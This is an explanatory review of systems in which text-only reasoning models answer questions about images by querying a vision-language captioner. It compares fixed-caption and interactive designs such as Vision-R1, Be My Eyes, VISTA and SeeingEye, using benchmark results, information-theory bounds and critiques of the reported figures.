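# Text reasoners that request visual details while they reason

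## Why is one fixed caption often not enough for a text reasoner?

A language model that accepts only text can still answer questions about a picture if another model describes the picture to it. Early in 2025, some of the strongest openly available reasoning models did not accept images, which gave researchers a practical reason to build such pairs. Researchers can also replace either model without retraining the other. In the simplest design, the text model must answer from a single description. Other designs let it request more details while it reasons, such as a closer description of one corner or the small print on a label.

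The model that handles the picture is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. In the usual design, described in *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025), an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connector network converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model, already trained on a large body of text, then trains on images paired with instructions. A VLM used to turn the image into text for another model is a *captioner*. The *reasoner* is the model that works out the answer, and here it is usually a text-only language model, which never receives the image.

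Before they answer, these reasoners write a long *chain of thought*, working notes in which they try a step, check it and often go back. They learn to do this in a few standard ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, engineers train a model further on worked examples until its output resembles them. In *reinforcement learning with checkable answers*, the model makes several attempts at a question, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In *distillation*, a student model learns from examples written by a teacher model. A *cold start* is a round of supervised training on example reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Without it, the early attempts may be too poor for any to be worth reinforcing.

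### The fixed-caption bridge in Vision-R1

A *fixed-caption bridge* is a pipeline in which the reasoner receives one description of the image and cannot ask for more. An *interactive bridge* lets it request more visual information before it answers. In a well-documented early case, *Vision-R1*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a fixed-caption bridge to generate training data. They wanted a VLM that reasons like DeepSeek-R1, in long chains full of doubts and checks. DeepSeek-R1 could write such chains but could not take images as input.

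1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM with 72 billion parameters, received an image, a question and the correct answer. It wrote a caption and a step-by-step solution, which the paper calls a "Pseudo-CoT".
2. The VLM then received the image and question again, together with that draft, and wrote a detailed description containing whatever the question required.
3. DeepSeek-R1 received the description in place of the image and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
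4. The researchers discarded every chain whose final answer differed from the known one, removed logically inconsistent chains by rule, and replaced some words so that the text read coherently.
5. They put the original image back beside each surviving chain.

The new set contains 200,000 examples built from two existing question sets of 100,000 and 260,000 items. Its chains retain the character of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The word "Wait" occurs 585,719 times in the new set, about three times per chain, compared with 2,300 times in the entire 100,000-item source set.

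Huang and colleagues then used these examples as a cold start for a VLM with 7 billion parameters, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics questions. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if both its format and its answer were right, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over three benchmarks of visual mathematics, the original VLM scored 49.6%. After the cold start it fell to 44.5%, a drop that the researchers put down to overlong chains with many wrong steps in them. They therefore held the chains to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 8,000 in the second, and the finished model reached 55.4%. Reinforcement learning without any cold start gave 50.7%. So the borrowed reasoning was worth having, though on this base model it only paid off after the second kind of training. (Whether a student of caption-based traces also learns to look at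 the picture is a separate matter.)

Steps 1 and 2 go through a draft solution because plain descriptions did not work. When the VLM was asked only to describe an image, it had no indication of which details the reasoning would need. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 then failed on "a massive amount" of the questions, but they don't give a rate. Their example is a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati from 2009 to 2019. The plain description mentioned that each bar had its value printed above it but gave none of the values. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in circles and eventually gave 34.2 for 2019, which it described as an assumption because the data were missing. The description written with the help of the draft included the correct figure, 40.1, and DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly.

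That remedy works partly because the captioner was given the correct answer, which helped it pick out the right details. This is fine for producing training data from questions with known answers, but a person who photographs a dial to find out what it reads has no answer to supply.

### Omission and invention

Suppose a photograph shows two pressure gauges with identical dials on a pipe, the left reading 6.2 bar and the right 4.8 bar. The question is which gauge reads higher, and by how much. The correct answer is the left one, by 1.4 bar. The captioner writes, "Two round pressure gauges with white faces stand side by side on a grey pipe." This caption is accurate, but a text reasoner cannot answer the question from it because it omits the readings.

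The missing needle positions are an *omission* in the caption. The reasoner may then write that the description does not give the readings and stop, or it may carry on as if it had them. It might write, for example, that the left gauge shows about 5 bar and the right about 7, so the right one is higher by 2. Each of these readings is an *invention*, a detail the reasoner supplies without support from its input. In the Kiribati case, the caption omitted the figure and DeepSeek-R1 invented one. It also labelled the figure as a guess, which a human reader would find useful but a program that checks only the final number would ignore.

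Omissions and inventions need different fixes. Omissions call for better descriptions or a way to ask for missing details. Inventions can occur even when the reasoner can ask, because it may guess instead. Filtering out wrong final answers doesn't reliably remove invented details either. A reasoner that guesses blindly which gauge reads higher will be right about half the time, and when it is, its reasoning chain will pass the filter even though it contains made-up readings. A lucky guess is much less likely when the question asks for the difference in bar, which is one reason to prefer questions with numerical answers when testing these systems.

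The captioner can also include the needed detail but get it wrong. If it misreads the right needle as 8.4 bar, the reasoner will subtract correctly but still give the wrong answer, that the right gauge is higher by 2.2 bar. VLMs often misread images even when they answer questions without a second model. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 1,000 questions directly from the images in MathVista, a benchmark of charts, diagrams and figures. It made 308 errors. They used GPT-5 to sort the errors by type, and it attributed 51.3% of them to perception, such as misreading a curve or table.

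### How much a caption can carry

Information theory gives an exact upper limit on what any caption can contribute. Write Q for the question, A for the correct answer, I for the image and C for the caption. The quantity I(A;C|Q), the conditional mutual information, measures in bits how much the caption reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the question. (The I in front of the bracket is the customary symbol for this measure and has nothing to do with the image.) If the captioner writes C from the image and the question alone, then

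I(A;C|Q) ≤ I(A;I|Q).

The caption cannot carry more about the answer than the image does. To see why, take the information that image and caption together give about the answer and split it up in both possible orders:

I(A;I,C|Q) = I(A;I|Q) + I(A;C|I,Q) = I(A;C|Q) + I(A;I|C,Q).

Someone who has the image learns nothing more about the answer from a caption derived from it, so I(A;C|I,Q) is zero. The last term, I(A;I|C,Q), is the information about the answer that the image would still add for someone who has read the caption, and it cannot be negative. The inequality follows, and the gap between its two sides equals this last term, which measures in bits what the caption omits about the answer. If the two gauges are equally likely to read higher, the answer to "which reads higher" carries one bit of information, which the photograph supplies and the caption about the grey pipe leaves out.

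Vision-R1 does not meet the condition on how C is produced, because its captioner worked from a draft written with access to the answer. Such a caption can include information about the answer that nobody could have got from the picture, so its success is weak evidence of what captions can do in ordinary use.

Further replies fit into the same account. Suppose the reasoner asks k times and receives replies D₁ to Dₖ. The total information is then

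I(A;C,D₁,…,Dₖ|Q) = I(A;C|Q) + Σⱼ I(A;Dⱼ|Q,C,D₁,…,Dⱼ₋₁).

No term in the sum is negative, so on average each reply either adds information or leaves the total unchanged. The total cannot exceed I(A;I|Q), as long as everything in the exchange comes from the image and the question. The reasoner can therefore ask for details that the caption left out, but it cannot recover a reading that glare has made illegible in the photograph.

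All this applies on average, and to an ideal reader that gives each reply the right weight. A real reasoner may accept a false reply as true. If it already has correct readings from the first caption, then asks an unnecessary follow-up and is wrongly told that the right gauge reads 8.4 bar, it can end up worse off than if it had never asked. A reasoner with more information available can therefore still give more wrong answers.

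A model may also fail to extract information that an image plainly contains. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, gave GPT-5-mini the stored images and text it needed to answer questions about past events, and it got 70.2% right. When they replaced the images with reference captions supplied with the dataset, accuracy rose to 91.6%. If the captions were written from the images, they added no information but put it in a form the model could use. Further description would not help when a model can already read every fact it needs but still answers wrongly. In between 28.9% and 32.2% of cases, depending on the memory system, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered separate test questions about every fact it needed but got the original question wrong.

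### Why asking takes fewer words

The inequality leaves room for a perfect fixed caption. "The left gauge reads higher, by 1.4 bar" would reach the upper limit in one sentence. Captions fall short of it for more ordinary reasons: the captioner may write before anyone has posed the question, it may have the question and fail to foresee which details the solution will use, or it may have room for only a few sentences. (Researchers also train captioners with rewards for supplying the useful details, which narrows the gap without any asking.)

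A caption written without knowing the question has to cover every detail a question might need. If a photograph of a control room contains 1,000 readable details, a complete caption lists all 1,000, even though answering a given question may require only one. A reasoner that can request details needs only to specify which of the 1,000 it needs, which takes about ten bits, and receive the value.

Giving the captioner the question removes most of that waste when the question names the details needed. In the gauge example, a sensible captioner would know to report both readings. Asking for details during reasoning keeps more of its advantage when each detail needed depends on the previous one. Suppose the reasoner must find the higher of two gauges, follow its pipe to a junction, take the branch whose valve is open, and so on, with a two-way choice at each point. The reasoner would request ten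 details to make ten such choices, while a description written in advance would have to include 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, to cover every route.

A captioner able to follow the pipes itself could describe just the one route that matters, and asking would then save nothing. The case for asking therefore assumes that the captioner reads images well but the reasoner is better at working out what to look for next. Experiments are needed to show how far real pairs of models fit that description.

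### How much do captions lose in practice?

The most direct measurement comes from Kim and colleagues, who study AI agents that store records of their past: screenshots from computer use, frames from games and simulated households, and photographs from a person's daily life. They started with 580 questions about such records and dropped 45 that their model answered without seeing any record. For the rest, they replaced the images with reference captions and had a judge model, GPT-6-Luna, decide whether all the facts behind the correct answer were still present. For one memory system, 245 questions passed. The researchers then had two VLMs write new captions for the images in the records for those 245 questions, and the judge repeated the test. Without showing the VLMs the questions, the researchers asked them to describe each image in three to six sentences for someone who could not see it,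 including any visible text and numbers.

| What the answering model received | Questions with all needed facts present | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | not measured | 53.9% |
| Reference captions | 100% (by selection) | 75.6% |
| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.3% | 48.6% |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 46.9% |
| Images plus captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | not measured | 52.1% |

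So a third or more of the answerable questions were no longer fully answerable. In most of these cases, the judge found only some of the required facts in the caption. This happened in 67 of the records captioned by Qwen3-VL-4B and 78 of those captioned by GPT-4o-mini, while the required facts were wholly missing in only 4 and 14, respectively. The judge returned no verdict on another 9 and 4 records, which are counted as losses in the table. Without those records, the shares of questions that stayed fully answerable would be about 70% and 62%.

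The captions left out or misreported details like the one in the gauge example. One question was about what appeared next to the mouse pointer on a screen. The answer was a small loading spinner, but GPT-4o-mini left it out and Qwen3-VL-4B called it a gear icon. On a photographed whiteboard, some resignation dates were crossed out. One captioner skipped the dates, and the other copied them without noting that they were crossed out.

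The 245 questions were limited to those that could be answered from the reference captions, which favours these captions in the comparison with images. At least one caption also goes beyond what is visible and nearly gives the answer away, by identifying the whiteboard's owner and stating what the crossings-out imply. Limiting captions to six sentences surely lost detail too, since that is too short to describe a crowded desktop fully. But any stored description has some limit, and here accuracy was lower with generated captions than with the images, by 5.3 points for one captioner and 7.0 for the other. The drop is smaller than the loss of facts might suggest, presumably because the answering model could not read many of those details from the images either.

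Research on robot memory gives indirect support. *RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that stores captions of what a robot's camera recorded with one that stores numerical representations of the frames and retrieves the frames themselves. On 21 queries in real buildings, with three commercial VLMs producing the answers, the caption system scored 74.8% to 80.5% and the visual system 90.0% to 93.3%. The gap was wider on 157 queries in simulated buildings, where the caption system scored 55.0% to 61.4% and the visual system 75.6% to 86.6%. These captions were also written before the queries, so finding a blue hat with a pink bow depended on an earlier caption having mentioned the bow. But the two systems differ in how they search as well as in what they store, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the captions.

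Results look much better when the captioner is given the question. Tu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL models write captions for ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 questions with images, and passed the captions to a text-only reasoner with 8 billion parameters. The reasoner answered 66.1% of the questions correctly with captions from the 3-billion-parameter captioner, 70.4% with those from the 7-billion one, 75.1% at 32 billion and 75.3% at 72 billion. They conclude that good captions can replace images in reasoning.

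That seems a fair reading for this kind of question. About 80% of ViRL39K is mathematics: geometry, charts, and problems whose content consists of labels, lengths and angles. These are easy to put into words, and the paper's captioner prompt includes the problem and asks for the details most relevant to it. The experiment has no condition without a caption, so we can't tell how many questions the reasoner would have answered from their text alone. It also has no condition in which a comparable model receives the image. A quarter of the answers were wrong even with the best captioner, and the experiment doesn't separate the causes, which could be omissions, misreadings or bad arithmetic. The 75% isn't comparable to the 61% and 67% from the memory study, because it is a share of correct answers and they are shares of records that still contain the necessary facts.

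Some pictures are also hard to describe in words. *VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that captions lose cues such as symmetry. It tested eight text-only models on 1,000 multiple-choice puzzles about topics such as rotation, symmetry and folding, using descriptions written by GPT-4o. The models scored between 22.8% and 28.0%, where random guessing gave 24.9%. But the commercial VLMs that received the images scored no more than 28.1%, against 51.4% for human participants. The puzzles were too hard for models of that generation even with the images, so the test cannot separate the effect of lost cues from the difficulty of the puzzles.

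The quality of the captioner also matters. Endo and Yeung-Levy tested a two-stage pipeline in which a VLM followed an instruction derived from the question, extracted the relevant visual details, and passed them to a text-only model. They then shrank each model separately. Cutting the language model inside the VLM from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points on the kinds of task used in training, and by 7 points on an outside benchmark. This was roughly as harmful as shrinking the reasoner, even on questions meant to test reasoning. Because the VLM had been told what to look for, the loss cannot come only from the captioner not knowing the question. A weak captioner that misjudges a needle in its first description may well misjudge it again when the reasoner asks about it specifically.

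## How does a reasoner question a captioner, and how much does asking add?

### Early question-asking pipelines

Researchers first built interactive bridges to get fuller captions. In *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT question BLIP-2, a strong VLM at the time, about pictures that ChatGPT could not see. The first question was always a request to describe the image in detail. ChatGPT then wrote nine more questions, each after seeing the earlier answers, and summarized the exchange in a caption. On 200 photographs containing 1,154 labelled objects, BLIP-2's own captions mentioned 383 of the objects and ChatGPT's summaries mentioned 586.

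However, human checkers judged only about two-thirds of BLIP-2's answers correct, and traced 94% of the faulty captions to its errors. BLIP-2 also tended to make up answers to questions that the image could not settle, so Zhu and colleagues prompted it to indicate uncertainty. It did so on 147 of 1,800 questions. People agreed that 88 of those 147 could not be answered from the image, and BLIP-2 would have answered another 30 incorrectly.

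A captioning system can stop after ten questions, but a system answering a particular question has to determine when it has enough information. In *IdealGPT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the reasoner, ChatGPT, made that decision. A VLM first wrote a short caption, because ChatGPT's questions were too generic without one. ChatGPT then split the main question into sub-questions, and the VLM answered each separately. A second ChatGPT prompt returned either an answer or a statement that it was not sure, with an explanation of what was missing. That explanation guided the next batch of sub-questions. In one example, the answer depended on whether two people were dating. The first batch established who they were and that they were watching something. The second asked about their expressions and body language, which gave ChatGPT enough information to decide.

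You et al. varied how many batches of targeted questions the system could ask when answering 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. Accuracy was 49.2% with one batch, 53.2% with up to two and 55.8% with up to four. When allowed four, the system used 1.8 on average. Every version asked at least one batch, so the gains show only what further batches add. The opening caption mattered about as much. When the researchers replaced it with longer but less accurate captions from two other VLMs, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 51.2% with one and 48.4% with the other.

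*ProReason* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among more roles. A dispatcher writes each query and sends it either to a vision expert, which has the image, or to an insight expert, which reasons over the notes so far. A referee then labels the question solvable or unsolvable from those notes. If the label is "solvable", a summarizer writes the answer. Otherwise, the dispatcher tries again. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the system scored 59.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, when limited to one loop, 61.3% with up to three loops and 61.6% with up to five. On MathVista, the corresponding scores were 52.3%, 54.2% and 54.9%.

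These are modest gains over a much simpler method. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the image and told it to reason step by step, it scored 58.5% on MMMU and 53.8% on MathVista. A stronger text model made more difference on MMMU. The system scored 57.0% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in every role, and 64.6% when the text-only Qwen2.5-72B took over the roles that don't need the image. The same change added only 0.8 points on MathVista.

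### A complete exchange about the gauges

This kind of division naturally suits a small VLM paired with a large text-only reasoner. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pair, and the two gauges from the earlier example show how it works.

Only the captioner receives the photograph and the question of which gauge reads higher, and by how much. The reasoner first sends a standard request for the exact question and a detailed description. The captioner repeats the question and writes that two round gauges with white faces stand side by side on a grey pipe. This description gives no readings, so the reasoner requests the range of the dials and the position of each needle. The captioner replies that both dials run from 0 to 10 bar, with the left needle just past 6 and the right one just short of 5.

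That shows which gauge reads higher, but not by how much. The reasoner asks how many small divisions lie between whole numbers and which mark each needle touches. The captioner counts five divisions, with the left needle on the first mark after 6 and the right needle on the last mark before 5. Each division is therefore 0.2 bar, so the gauges read 6.2 and 4.8 bar, and the reasoner concludes that the left one is higher by 1.4 bar. The captioner then writes the final answer.

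The request about divisions depended on the reply about the needles. It also only required the captioner to count marks, which is easier than reading a dial. Because the captioner had the question from the start, a more capable one would have made both requests unnecessary.

### How Be My Eyes trains its captioner

In Be My Eyes, the two models exchange up to five turns, and the captioner writes the final answer even though the reasoner has done most of the thinking. Only the captioner has the image, so it can reject a conclusion that doesn't fit the picture. It can also overrule a correct one. Huang and colleagues don't report how often either happens.

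Captioners that had no special training sometimes abandoned their role or overlooked details, so the researchers created practice conversations for them:

1. They took computer-generated charts, diagrams and figures from a public collection and had GPT-4o write questions that required the image.
2. GPT-4o answered each question from its text alone, and again with the image. The researchers treated the answer given with the image as correct.
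3. GPT-4o then played both captioner and reasoner, in up to eight conversations per question. The researchers kept one that reached the answer from step 2.
4. They dropped questions that GPT-4o had answered without the image, and questions that no conversation had solved.

This left 12,145 questions, each with an image and a conversation. The captioner trained on every message written in its role, including the final answers. The reasoner was not trained.

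The labels are GPT-4o's own answers, so some are presumably wrong. Lucky guesses can also pass this filter, since eight blind guesses among four options will include the right one 90% of the time. The researchers dropped questions that no conversation solved, and they report that the pictures in these questions were typically too complex or abstract to convey in text. Dropping them makes sense for training, since a failed conversation is a poor example to copy, but it means that the captioner practised only on pictures GPT-4o had managed to put into words. The paper does not give the number of questions dropped.

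The main results use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the captioner. The "text-only GPT-4o" in the table is GPT-4o without the image. Huang and colleagues call it GPT-4.

| What answers the question | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the image | 54.0% | 39.8% | 65.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, question text only | 54.8% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and trained captioner | 67.4% | 57.2% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
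| Text-only GPT-4o, question text only | 48.9% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| Text-only GPT-4o and trained captioner | 64.6% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, with the image | 68.3% | 56.7% | 65.6% | 36.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 and its captioner beat GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks. The largest margin was 12.1 points on MathVision, which tests competition mathematics, but this is weak evidence of better vision because DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6% without any information from the image, already more than GPT-4o scored with it. On MathVista, however, the captioner nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's score. Replacing the captioner with InternVL3-8B raised DeepSeek-R1's scores by a further 0.4 to 2.3 points on every benchmark.

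The last three rows measure more cleanly how much is lost by giving the reasoner text instead of the image, because the reasoner stays the same. Conversation recovered 81% of what GPT-4o gains from having the image on MMMU, 75% on MMMU Pro and 53% on MathVision. On MathVista the pair did better than GPT-4o with the image, but mostly because of the captioner, which scored 67.7% on its own after training. Consulting GPT-4o added only 0.6 points.

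### One turn against several

Huang and colleagues tested how much follow-up questions help by limiting the captioner to a single reply. They ran this test only with GPT-4o as the reasoner. The numbers of benchmark questions below assume the usual test sets, since they do not specify which sets they used.

| Benchmark | One turn | Up to five turns | Gain | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
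| MMMU (900 questions) | 64.0% | 64.6% | 0.6 points | about 5 |
| MMMU Pro (1,730) | 48.3% | 49.9% | 1.6 points | about 28 |
| MathVista (1,000) | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.1 points | about 11 |
| MathVision (3,040) | 31.0% | 32.8% | 1.8 points | about 55 |

The captioner's first description provided nearly all of the gain on three benchmarks: 96% on MMMU, 92% on MMMU Pro and 97% on MathVista. On MMMU, it raised the reasoner's score from 48.9% to 64.0%, and all further turns together raised it only to 64.6%. Follow-up questions provided a large share of the gain only on MathVision, at 45%, but the total gain there was just 4 points.

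Some of these gains could easily be chance. Suppose the system answers b questions correctly only with several turns and c only with one turn, so the gain is b − c. If the two versions are equally good, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to fall in either group, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(b + c). A gain of 11 questions on MathVista exceeds two standard deviations only if b + c is at most 30, which is 3% of the questions. Two systems that conduct different conversations will probably differ on more questions than that. For a gain of five questions on MMMU, the limit is six.

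The evidence is stronger when the four benchmarks are combined, with about 99 extra correct answers out of 6,670. If 15% of the answers changed, the standard deviation would be about 32 questions, a third of the gain. A small average benefit of about 1.5 points therefore seems likely to be real, although the tests aren't fully independent because MMMU Pro is a revised version of MMMU.

It's less clear that asking caused the gain. In the one-turn version, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the reasoner gives the final answer, while in the full system the captioner does. The comparison therefore changes both whether the reasoner can ask questions and which model answers, and some of the gain could come from having the model that sees the image answer. The captioner was also trained on conversations with several turns, where it could leave details for later. A captioner trained to put everything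 into a single message might have matched the full system.

Training the captioner added more than the extra turns on three of the four benchmarks. Without that training, the five-turn system scored 62.7%, 49.1%, 65.1% and 30.6%, in the order of the table. The turn test used GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1, so a stronger reasoner may make better use of follow-ups than GPT-4o did.

### Training the reasoner to ask

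In Be My Eyes the captioner reads the whole conversation, including any tentative answer from the reasoner, which may bias it towards agreeing. VISTA, the system in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), prevents this by giving its captioner only the image and one short query at a time, without the original question, the answer options or the earlier exchange. The captioner answers simple queries about whether something is present, what it looks like, where it is, how many there are, what someone is doing or what text appears. It is instructed to reject any query that calls for interpretation or several steps at once. A request to compare the two gauges and subtract would break that rule, so the reasoner would have to ask about each gauge separately.

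The questions are meant to stop the system from answering by association. In one example, the question was whether some men were assembling parts of a building. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was given the image, answered yes based on the scaffolding and work clothes. VISTA's reasoner asked what the men were doing and correctly answered no.

Here the reasoner needed training, so Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 641 questions. They rewarded only correct final answers and left the captioner unchanged. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the captioner and a text-only reasoner with 7 billion parameters.

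| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone, reasoning step by step | 47.42% | 52.67% | 77.60% |
| VLM alone, after reinforcement learning | 44.52% | 53.33% | 77.96% |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.29% | 46.67% | 68.86% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.79% | 50.00% | 76.40% |

SpuriVerse consists of 1,200 questions built around misleading cues like the scaffolding. The trained reasoner beat the best result for the VLM alone by 6.4 points there, or about 76 questions, which is too many for sampling error to explain. On ordinary pictures the restricted channel gave no such advantage, and an untrained reasoner lost almost nine points on SeedBench. A model that reasons well in text evidently doesn't always ask the right questions. Ye and colleagues also left out charts and scientific figures because, they argue, short factual replies convey them poorly.

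Ye and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for keeping the channel narrow. If the reasoner can ask T queries and each has K possible replies, including a rejection, the expected gap between its training error and its error on new data is at most √(2T log K). But they measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. With one query and two possible replies, the bound is already √(2 log 2), or about 1.18. It therefore puts no useful limit on the gap for any system that can learn something from a reply, and the case for the narrow channel rests on the experiments.

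### SeeingEye and its shared record

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from repeated requests than Be My Eyes does. Its captioner, which the paper calls a translator, is a 3-billion-parameter VLM, and its reasoner is a text-only model with 8 billion parameters. The two models pass a written record of the image back and forth and revise it, rather than holding a conversation.

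The translator starts with the image, the question and an empty record. In each step it notes what it observes, chooses a visual tool if it needs one, and updates the record. It can read text, parse a table or caption a selected region. To caption a region, the system divides the image into a four-by-four grid, has a VLM pick the cells that matter for the question, then crops them and describes the crop. The translator stops when its confidence in the record passes a threshold, or after three steps.

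The reasoner then has up to three steps, in which it can also run Python code. It answers if it rates its confidence at 0.9 or above. Otherwise it can specify which labels, regions or relations it still needs, and the translator starts another round with that request attached to the record. The reasoner has to answer after at most three rounds. Since the translator and the reasoner can each take up to three steps per round, the limit is 18 steps per question.

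In the paper's worked example, the question is which animal appears in a poster. The first record describes a church building. The grid tool picks out the poster, and the close-up caption mentions a person holding a dove, which the translator adds to the record. The reasoner answers in the first round without having to ask for this detail, because the translator had already found it in its own search, guided by the question.

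Zhang and colleagues credit much of their system's performance to the structure of the record, which they contrast with plain text. But the format they publish puts everything visible in the image into a single free-text field. Its only other fields are for the translator's confidence and the reasoner's request. They did not test the same system with an ordinary description in place of the record.

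### Why the three-round gain is hard to trust

The key test limits the number of rounds. On MMMU-Pro Vision, a version of MMMU-Pro in which the question text is part of the picture, Zhang and colleagues report 34.21% with one round, 36.84% with two and 44.62% with three. Their main results, which also allow three rounds, instead give SeeingEye 33.33% on the Vision version and 44.62% on the Standard one. Without this discrepancy, the gain of more than ten points would be strong evidence for asking.

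There are a few ways to reconcile the figures. The whole test may have used the Standard version and been mislabelled as Vision, in which case the ten-point gain stands. Or only the last figure may come from the Standard results, in which case the Vision scores would be 34.21%, 36.84% and 33.33%, and three rounds would be slightly worse than one. The main results could also have swapped the two versions, but this is unlikely because every other model in the comparison scored lower on Vision than on Standard.

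The second round added 2.6 points and the third added 7.8, which gives some reason for doubt. Gains usually shrink from round to round, as they did in ProReason, because each round can only help with questions that earlier rounds left open.

The percentages also suggest that the three scores may not come from the same test set. Thirteen correct answers out of 38 make 34.21%, and 14 make 36.84%, but no number of correct answers out of 38 gives 44.62%. If the first two scores do come from 38 questions, the second round added one correct answer, and the third score comes from a different set. The paper doesn't state how many questions the test used, and a larger set could produce all three figures. As they stand, the October 2025 figures can't count as evidence that repeated requests work, despite the ten-point gain.

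A second discrepancy is in the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a VLM four times the size of SeeingEye's reasoner. It scores 51.56% on MMMU in the main results, where SeeingEye scores 60.78%, but 60.67% in the cost comparison, where its score is labelled as the best of three runs. On the 900 questions of the MMMU validation set, SeeingEye leads by 83 questions using the first score and by one using the second.

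"Best of three" probably means that Zhang and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of the VLM's three attempts was right. If it meant the best complete run, the VLM's score would have risen by 82 questions from one run to another, which is hard to believe because a run's total would have a standard deviation of only 15 questions even if every answer were a coin toss. Counting any correct attempt would favor the VLM, because in ordinary use nobody can tell which of the three attempts to pick, whereas SeeingEye gives one answer. A majority vote over the three attempts would be a fairer comparison, and would probably score between 51.56% and 60.67%.

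The MMMU-Pro scores also don't match those in other papers. Zhang and colleagues report 23.60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Standard version, lower than the 3-billion-parameter model in the same table. Huang and colleagues report 39.8% for it on MMMU Pro. Different prompts or ways of extracting answers could produce such a gap, and they would also affect SeeingEye's margin over its rivals. Zhang and colleagues also have little evidence for their claim that performance rises with a stronger reasoner. A 14-billion-parameter reasoner scored 54.67% on the 150-question development set and the 8-billion one scored 52.67%, a difference of three questions.

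### When should the reasoner stop asking?

Extra turns can spoil correct answers as well as repair wrong ones. Write p for the share of questions that are right after one turn, r for the share of wrong answers that later turns repair, and s for the share of right answers that they spoil. The net gain is

(1 − p)r − ps.

On MathVista, Be My Eyes had p = 0.672 and gained 0.011. Later turns therefore repaired 3.4% of the wrong answers if they spoiled none of the right ones, or 7.5% if they spoiled 2%. A system that stops once it has enough information can keep s small, but Be My Eyes relies only on a five-turn limit to end the exchange. Some right answers were lost somewhere in the exchange, since GPT-4o missed some MMMU Pro questions when working through the captioner that it had answered correctly with the image.

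The decision to stop matters more than the wording of the questions, at least in ProReason. Zhou and colleagues replaced one role at a time with a weaker model and measured the change in MMMU score. A weaker dispatcher, which writes the questions, lowered the score by 0.7 points. A weaker vision expert lowered it by 7.1 points, and a weaker referee, which decides whether to continue, lowered it by 10.1. The referee's job is hard because it has to detect missing information even when the notes read well.

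Even when the referee notices a problem, the follow-up question may not help. In one of ProReason's failures, the vision expert read a clock showing 4:30 as 6:25. None of the answer options was 6:25, so the referee correctly marked the question unsolvable. The dispatcher then asked the insight expert which option was closest to 6:25, rather than asking for another look at the clock. The insight expert chose 6:30, and after this extra round the referee accepted an answer based on the original misreading.

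As a partial remedy, ProReason erases its notes and starts again, up to five times, if five queries in a row fail to satisfy the referee. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised accuracy on MMMU from 60.1% to 61.6%. A fresh start can remove a false observation, but only if the referee has objected to it, and in the clock example the referee had stopped objecting.

SeeingEye and IdealGPT let the reasoner judge its own confidence. Zhang and colleagues don't check whether a stated confidence of 0.9 means that the answer is right nine times in ten. An overconfident reasoner will answer from a description with too little detail, which in practice makes the system a fixed-caption bridge. If the reasoner is too cautious, it will ask about things it already knows.

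### What the extra turns cost

Each new request usually means processing the earlier exchange again. If the first message has F tokens and each turn adds m more, k turns require the reasoner to read

kF + mk(k − 1)/2

tokens in all. With F = 600 and m = 200, a single turn takes 600 tokens and five turns take 5,000. Storing the processed text between turns reduces the expense, though the captioner still has to produce each reply before the reasoner can continue.

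ProReason limits this growth by keeping only the experts' conclusions. On MathVista it read an average of 2,239 tokens per question, compared with 3,093 for ReAct, a method that keeps the full history of its reasoning and requests. ProReason still took 24.8 seconds per question, about twice the 12.0 seconds GPT-4o-mini took when reasoning step by step with the image, and scored 1.1 points higher. The number of passes varied by benchmark, averaging 2.13 per question on MathVista and only 1.28 on MME, which is easier.

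SeeingEye's costs show the same pattern. At official prices, it spent an average of 1.16 cents per MMMU question, more than three-quarters of it on reading input rather than writing output. The three runs of the 32-billion-parameter VLM cost 1.23 cents, if the published figure covers all three. A single run would then cost about 0.41 cents, so SeeingEye would cost nearly three times as much as asking the large VLM once, despite using much smaller models.

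Long exchanges can also clutter the reasoner's input. *PixelEyes* (2026) argues that when a system looks at an image repeatedly, the exchange gets longer and noisy crops pile up in it. It proposes using a specialised perception model to locate things instead.

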